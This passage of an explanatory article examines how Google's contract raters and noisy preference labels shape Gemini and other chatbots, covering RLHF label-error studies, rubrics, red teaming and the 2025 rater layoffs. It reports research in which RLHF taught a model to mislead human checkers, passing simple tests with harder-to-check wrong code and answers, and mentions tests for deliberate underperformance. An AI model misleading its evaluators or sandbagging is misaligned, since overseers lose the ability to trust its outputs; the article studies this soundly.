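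These error rates are extreme. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who flips a coin and is therefore right half the time. Under that assumption, raters who are otherwise always right would have to guess on 40 percent of their tasks to get 20 percent of labels wrong, and on 80 percent to get 40 percent wrong. Even very hurried raters probably don't guess that often.

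*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), an earlier paper by three Google researchers, looks more alarming. It also used direct preference optimization, for summarizing Reddit posts and for dialogue. When fewer than 30 percent of labels were wrong, raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

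Part of the explanation is that Nishimori and colleagues stopped at 40 percent, just before the benefit of training drops steeply. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so the benefit must vanish by the time the error rate reaches 50 percent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their original human labels already contained mistakes. Gao and colleagues put typical error rates in preference data at 20 to 40 percent. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 40 percent of them at random would leave 45 percent wrong, well into the range where Gao and colleagues saw a collapse.

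Two other differences probably matter. Gao and colleagues trained a model about a quarter the size of Llama 3.2 3B, which could already follow instructions well, so wrong labels could harm Llama less. They also used the same reward model to supply the correct labels and judge the results, so their win rate measured the same preferences that the wrong labels had distorted. GPT-4o-mini judged helpfulness by its own standard, and bad labels may have lowered helpfulness less by that standard.

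The bigger limitation for safety is that win rates can hide rare dangerous answers. Nishimori and colleagues measured helpfulness over many ordinary prompts. If bad labels made one answer in 200 dangerous, the win rate would fall by at most half a percentage point, too little to stand out in the table. In both papers the errors were random or close to it, so neither tested what happens when all the raters miss the same problem.

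### Training on shared errors

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, offer a theory of how shared errors could get into a model. They are mainly concerned with distress. Raters who spend months reading disturbing material, as Rachael Sawyer's project required, might come to prefer answers that comfort and validate the user. But their arithmetic works for any condition that pushes raters in the same direction, including a deadline. Let p₀ be how often raters would prefer answer A under good conditions, f the share of labels they produce under bad conditions, and δ the change in their preference under those conditions. Then

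observed preference for A = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose raters with enough time would split evenly between a fluent answer with a false claim and a plainer, correct one. If they run out of time on 20 percent of tasks, and on those tasks are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the false answer, they will choose it 53 percent of the time overall. Collecting more labels would measure that rate more precisely but would not bring it back to 50 percent.

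Training can then amplify the shift. By the formula for reward models, a 53 percent preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.12 points for the false answer. In theory, fully optimizing a chatbot multiplies its odds of giving the false answer rather than the correct one by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. That factor is about 1.3 with λ at 0.5, as in the Gao experiments, and about 3.3 with λ at 0.1, as in the Nishimori experiments. Real training doesn't fully optimize the chatbot, so these numbers illustrate how the amplification works and don't predict its size.

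The values of f and δ are also invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and they say they have no direct evidence that the effect has occurred in RLHF raters. One of their tests would check whether raters' preferences drift as their exposure to disturbing content adds up, but only companies with records of individual raters could run it.

An experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit what human checkers tend to miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) noticed that students checking computer programs usually wrote just two or three simple tests. The researchers then trained a model with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, its programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but students with ten minutes per program approved them 14 percentage points more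 often, and the share of wrong verdicts rose from 31 to 46 percent. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people typically look for.

The team ran a similar experiment on questions about long passages, from the same collection that Parrish and colleagues used. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, who had three minutes to judge each answer. These evaluators misjudged 43 percent of the model's answers before RLHF and 58.5 percent after it, which is worse than random guessing. They earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, or $30 to $60 an hour if they worked without a break. That is well above what GlobalLogic's raters made, but it didn't prevent the errors.

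This is weaker evidence about deadlines than it seems, because the time limits applied to the people who tested the finished models, and no group did the same checks without a limit. In the experiment that ended at 58.5 percent, the reward model was trained on labels from evaluators with no time limit, so hurried labels can't explain why the chatbot became misleading. The models were also small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and the size of the effect may be quite different in Gemini. But if training on human approval removes the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones take longer to find, and a time limit that was long enough for one version of a chatbot may be too short for the next.

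## How far deployed models depend on contract raters

Google suggests that it doesn't train Gemini on raters' labels, in which case bad labels couldn't make the model worse through training. In the Guardian article that Casilli reprinted, the company says ratings are one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Android Authority published almost the same statement from a Google spokesperson in late 2024.

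The raters describe a more hands-on job. They rewrote answers, and Rebecca Jackson-Artis said she was entering information into the model. WIRED saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train an AI system that would rate answers automatically.

### How both accounts could be true

The statement's meaning depends on the word "directly". A preference label trains a reward model, whose scores then change the chatbot. An engineer could fairly call that an indirect effect, though few Guardian readers would guess that the statement allows for it. Ratings also have an indirect effect when a manager uses an evaluation to choose which version of Gemini to release.

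The statement also covers only ratings, not rewritten answers, so Google could train Gemini to imitate rewrites without contradicting itself. Google has used similar wording about search for years. A former search rater explains in Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* that raters do not "directly" affect any website's ranking, but that Google uses their data to give its algorithms examples of good and bad results.

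The raters could also be mistaken about how Google used their work. Jackson-Artis may have been typing corrections that Google used only for evaluation, and she had no way to check. Another rater told the Guardian, "We had no idea where it was going, how it was being used."

### Human ratings in Google's own documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card from September 2026, reports safety scores from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. (A model card is a developer's public summary of how it built and tested a model, and red teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses.) But people still do some of the evaluation. The company's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, from May 2026, lists both automated and human evaluations during and after training.

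The clearest source on training is *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report that Google published a month before the layoffs. The reward used to train Gemini 2.5 combined the score from a reward model trained on human preference data with grades from a "critic", a language model that Google prompted to judge answers against criteria written in advance.

So human preferences did shape Gemini, which rules out the broadest reading of Google's statement unless those preferences came from people other than contract raters, such as Google's employees or users. But Google has paid raters for this before. For *Gemma* (2024), a family of open models based on Gemini research, it collected pairs of preferences from human raters and trained a reward model on them, "similarly to Gemini". Before release, people also compared the Gemma models with a rival on about 400 basic safety prompts and preferred the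 larger Gemma 63.5 percent of the time.

The documents that WIRED reviewed are also consistent with this history. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it built models to imitate human preferences so that it could evaluate answers automatically, alongside blind comparisons by human raters. A plan to train an automated rater on GlobalLogic's ratings would not have been new for Google.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked Google for its main sources of new human-made data. In its answers, published as Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google declined to name them, saying such details could help people attack AI systems. That is a sensible reason to keep a dataset private but a poor one to withhold a vendor's name, especially when the press has already reported that GlobalLogic's raters work on Gemini. When asked about workers' pay, locations and protections,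 Google pointed to guidelines that recommend paying more than the local living wage, but gave no details for Gemini. Stanford gave Google zero points on both questions.

Google told Stanford that when Gemini's behavior needs improvement, it uses AI-generated data together with "human intervention to revise responses". This sounds much like the rewriting that super raters describe, but no one has confirmed whether GlobalLogic's raters did this work for Gemini's training data.

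### What can replace a rater

Google told Stanford that its methods for generating this data are loosely inspired by Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, such as not helping with violence. The model drafts an answer, critiques it against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewrites. An AI can also use the same principles to pick the better answer in each pair, which produces preference labels without a human rater. People still have to write the principles and check how the model interprets them, because a vague principle can cause the same mistake in every label that relies on it.

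An automated rater is an AI system that scores another model's answers. Google (2025) says it uses them for both evaluation and labeling. To test one, a developer usually compares its ratings with human ones, so careless human ratings can still do damage. If the human raters had no time to open the cited pages, an automated rater that agrees with them 95 percent of the time may look excellent while missing the same false claims they missed. The developer needs fewer human ratings than before, but each one affects many more scores.

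Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run code to see whether it works or compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution. Someone still has to supply the problems and the tests, and the tests have to be more thorough than the two simple ones in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

No program can check advice about chemotherapy in this way, so developers pay specialists to write scoring criteria, often called rubrics. For the bladder cancer question, an oncologist might require an answer to name the standard drugs and explain that the choice depends on the stage of the disease. An AI system then checks thousands of answers against the rubric. The critic in *Gemini 2.5* worked on this principle. The oncologist may need hours to write one rubric, but doesn't have to read each answer. If the oncologist forgets a criterion, an answer could earn full marks and still contain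 a dangerous sentence.

### The move to specialists

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains why rubrics have become a large business. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work, except in software, where programs could check the results. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in fields without such checks.

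Mercor, a recruiting start-up founded in 2023 that now sells training data, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That is about 15 to 17 times the number of GlobalLogic raters working for Google before the 2025 layoffs. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) puts the number of agency contractors working on OpenAI's models at more than 10,000. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that some specialists earn $100 an hour or more.

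Demand for human work clearly hasn't collapsed, but these figures don't show whether it has grown, because they cover single companies at single moments, and Mercor benefits from looking big. The new workforce also resembles the old one. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, a description that would also fit GlobalLogic's super raters.

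Their jobs don't appear to be more secure. 凤凰网 describes Katya, a former journalist who lost her content marketing work to ChatGPT. She answered an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour, was interviewed by an AI named Melvin and agreed to install monitoring software. Mercor put her on a project with several hundred people who wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed scoring criteria. Nobody told her which company's model she was training. She liked the work and had started saving for an apartment, but the project was paused after two days and then canceled.

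Two eight-hour days at the advertised minimum would have earned her $720. A generalist rater at GlobalLogic made about $700 in a 40-hour week at $17.47 an hour, the average in the union's pay survey, and some raters there kept their jobs for more than a year. A high hourly rate is worth much less to someone who can't predict how many hours they will get.

Developers still buy the kind of work that GlobalLogic's generalists did, at least sometimes from the same companies that supply specialists. Katya's next job at Mercor, for example, was scoring chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English.

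Specialists also have more reason to worry than generalists, because a developer can reuse a good rubric after the specialist who wrote it has gone, but needs new ratings whenever a model changes. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) describes professionals who train AI as working themselves out of a career.

Developers still seem to value human judgment. Tech Times UK reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools to review ChatGPT prompts. Andrew Lauzon says managers at GlobalLogic recommended a similar use of AI tools.

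### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

GlobalLogic's raters worked on content safety, and some handled "sensitivity tasks" with prompts such as "when is corruption good?" Rachael Sawyer at first flagged violent and sexual material only occasionally, but it became all she did, with ten minutes for each task. The raters' work is only one layer of protection. Google (2026) describes safety filters outside the model that can block harmful answers that training failed to prevent.

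People other than contract raters investigate whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Google assigns red teaming to specialists in safety, policy and security, and brings in independent experts for external evaluations. It tests for dangerous capabilities in what it calls assurance evaluations. It tightly controls the data for these tests and gives the people training the model only high-level findings, which makes it harder to tune the model to pass them.

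Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, describes how the company assessed the risk of cyberattacks. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, broke them into stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and estimated how much of the work AI could automate. This analysis requires a security expert and can't be done by a generalist rater working against a timer.

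Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Independent testers examined the first three. The company also checked for deliberate underperformance on tests, and a separate alignment assessment covers cases where a model breaks the rules of a task or does more than it should. None of this resembles the work GlobalLogic's raters describe, so their deadlines are not evidence that Google rushed its testing for bioweapons risks.

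Raters can still influence how deceptive a model is without running the deception tests. If they consistently prefer confident answers because they have no time to check them, training can teach the model to sound confident when it is wrong, a problem that specialists might detect later.

### Glue, rocks and slurs

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews, the feature advised one user to put glue on pizza so the cheese would stick and another to eat rocks. Google called the questions "edge cases" and removed the answers by hand. The Christian Science Monitor mentioned both answers in its report on GlobalLogic workers' complaints, but that alone does not show that the problems the workers described caused the answers.

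The answers suggest a different cause. The glue tip came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. AI Overviews had found real pages and presented their jokes as fact. A rater would have passed such an answer on sourcing but failed it on factuality, without needing a medical degree or 30 minutes. Most likely no rater saw these answers before the public did.

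Rare errors are hard to catch by sampling. If one answer in 100,000 is this absurd, raters who check 1,000 answers have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, however careful they are. If the product gives ten million answers a day, about 100 of them will be this absurd.

The timing is also evidence against blaming tighter deadlines for the glue answer. One rater described a cut from 30 minutes to 15, but that came after the answer, as did Google's rule against skipping unfamiliar subjects. Raters on Bard did have very short time limits in 2023, so haste could still have played some part in how Google developed its models.

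One super rater told the Guardian that the errors hadn't surprised people who worked on the model, because they had "seen a lot of crazy stuff". If so, at least some raters were noticing bad answers, but it's unclear what Google did with their warnings. The rater remembered that a push for quality began immediately after the incident but didn't last.

In the second case, the rules themselves changed. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines, which the Guardian saw. They allowed Gemini to repeat hate speech, sexually explicit material or lies from a user's prompt without committing a safety violation, as long as it didn't produce them itself. Sawyer said the change had begun in February. Before then, Gemini couldn't use racial slurs at all, and afterwards it could repeat one the user had written.

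Google replied that its policies on hate speech had not changed, though the standard the raters applied plainly had. Google's reply could be technically true if the policy always concerned what Gemini generates and the new guideline only clarified how to treat quotations. Allowing some repetition is reasonable, since a chatbot that can never repeat abuse can't translate a threatening message for the person who received it. In December 2024, Google had also added an exception to its rules on using generative AI for cases, such as education or art, where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. But the guideline, as the Guardian describes it, required no such benefit.

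Raters didn't make that decision, and even a rater with excellent pay and unlimited time would have had to approve the same answers. The guideline is evidence of what Google or GlobalLogic was willing to accept, not of whether hurried raters make mistakes.

The rule change also makes Gemini's safety harder to track over time. Suppose raters found violations in 5 percent of a set of answers under the old rules, and a fifth of those violations were repeated slurs or similar material. Under the new rules, which don't count that material, the same answers would have a violation rate of 4 percent, so Gemini would look safer even though it hadn't changed.

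### Before and after the 2025 cuts

If losing hundreds of raters made Gemini less safe, later models might show it, but Google's published safety scores are poorly suited to finding out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared in November, three months after the August layoffs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refer back to it for their evaluation methods, which should make the three models easier to compare with one another. But all three came out after the cuts, so comparing them can't show whether safety changed from before the layoffs.

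The scores also give only the difference between two models, not the absolute level for either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists a change of −3.9 percent in text safety compared with Gemini 3 Flash. The minus sign presumably means fewer violations, because the company calls the newer model better on safety overall. But the company also describes the scores as changes in "performance", which would make this a decline. Even if violations fell, the rate could have dropped from 5 percent to about 1 percent or from 20 percent to about 16.

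A full set of scores from before and after August 2025 wouldn't settle the matter either. Each new Gemini differs from the last in much more than its ratings, GlobalLogic had been losing raters since early 2025, and another vendor may have taken over some of the work. To isolate the effect of the cuts, Google would have to train the same model twice, once on ratings from before them and once on ratings from after. The record does show that Google could keep releasing models without the people it had lost. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than a dozen cards between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, which appeared less than a year apart.

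Cuts among data annotators at xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok, provide little evidence of how a model changes after such workers leave. The HR Digest reported the cuts in the same week in September 2025 that the GlobalLogic layoffs became news. Later that month, *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described the model's overall risk of malicious use and loss of control as low. xAI had reused the refusal test from Grok 4, which checks whether a model will help with serious crimes, so the two models' results on it should be comparable. But xAI must have done most of the work on Grok 4 Fast while those annotators still had their jobs.
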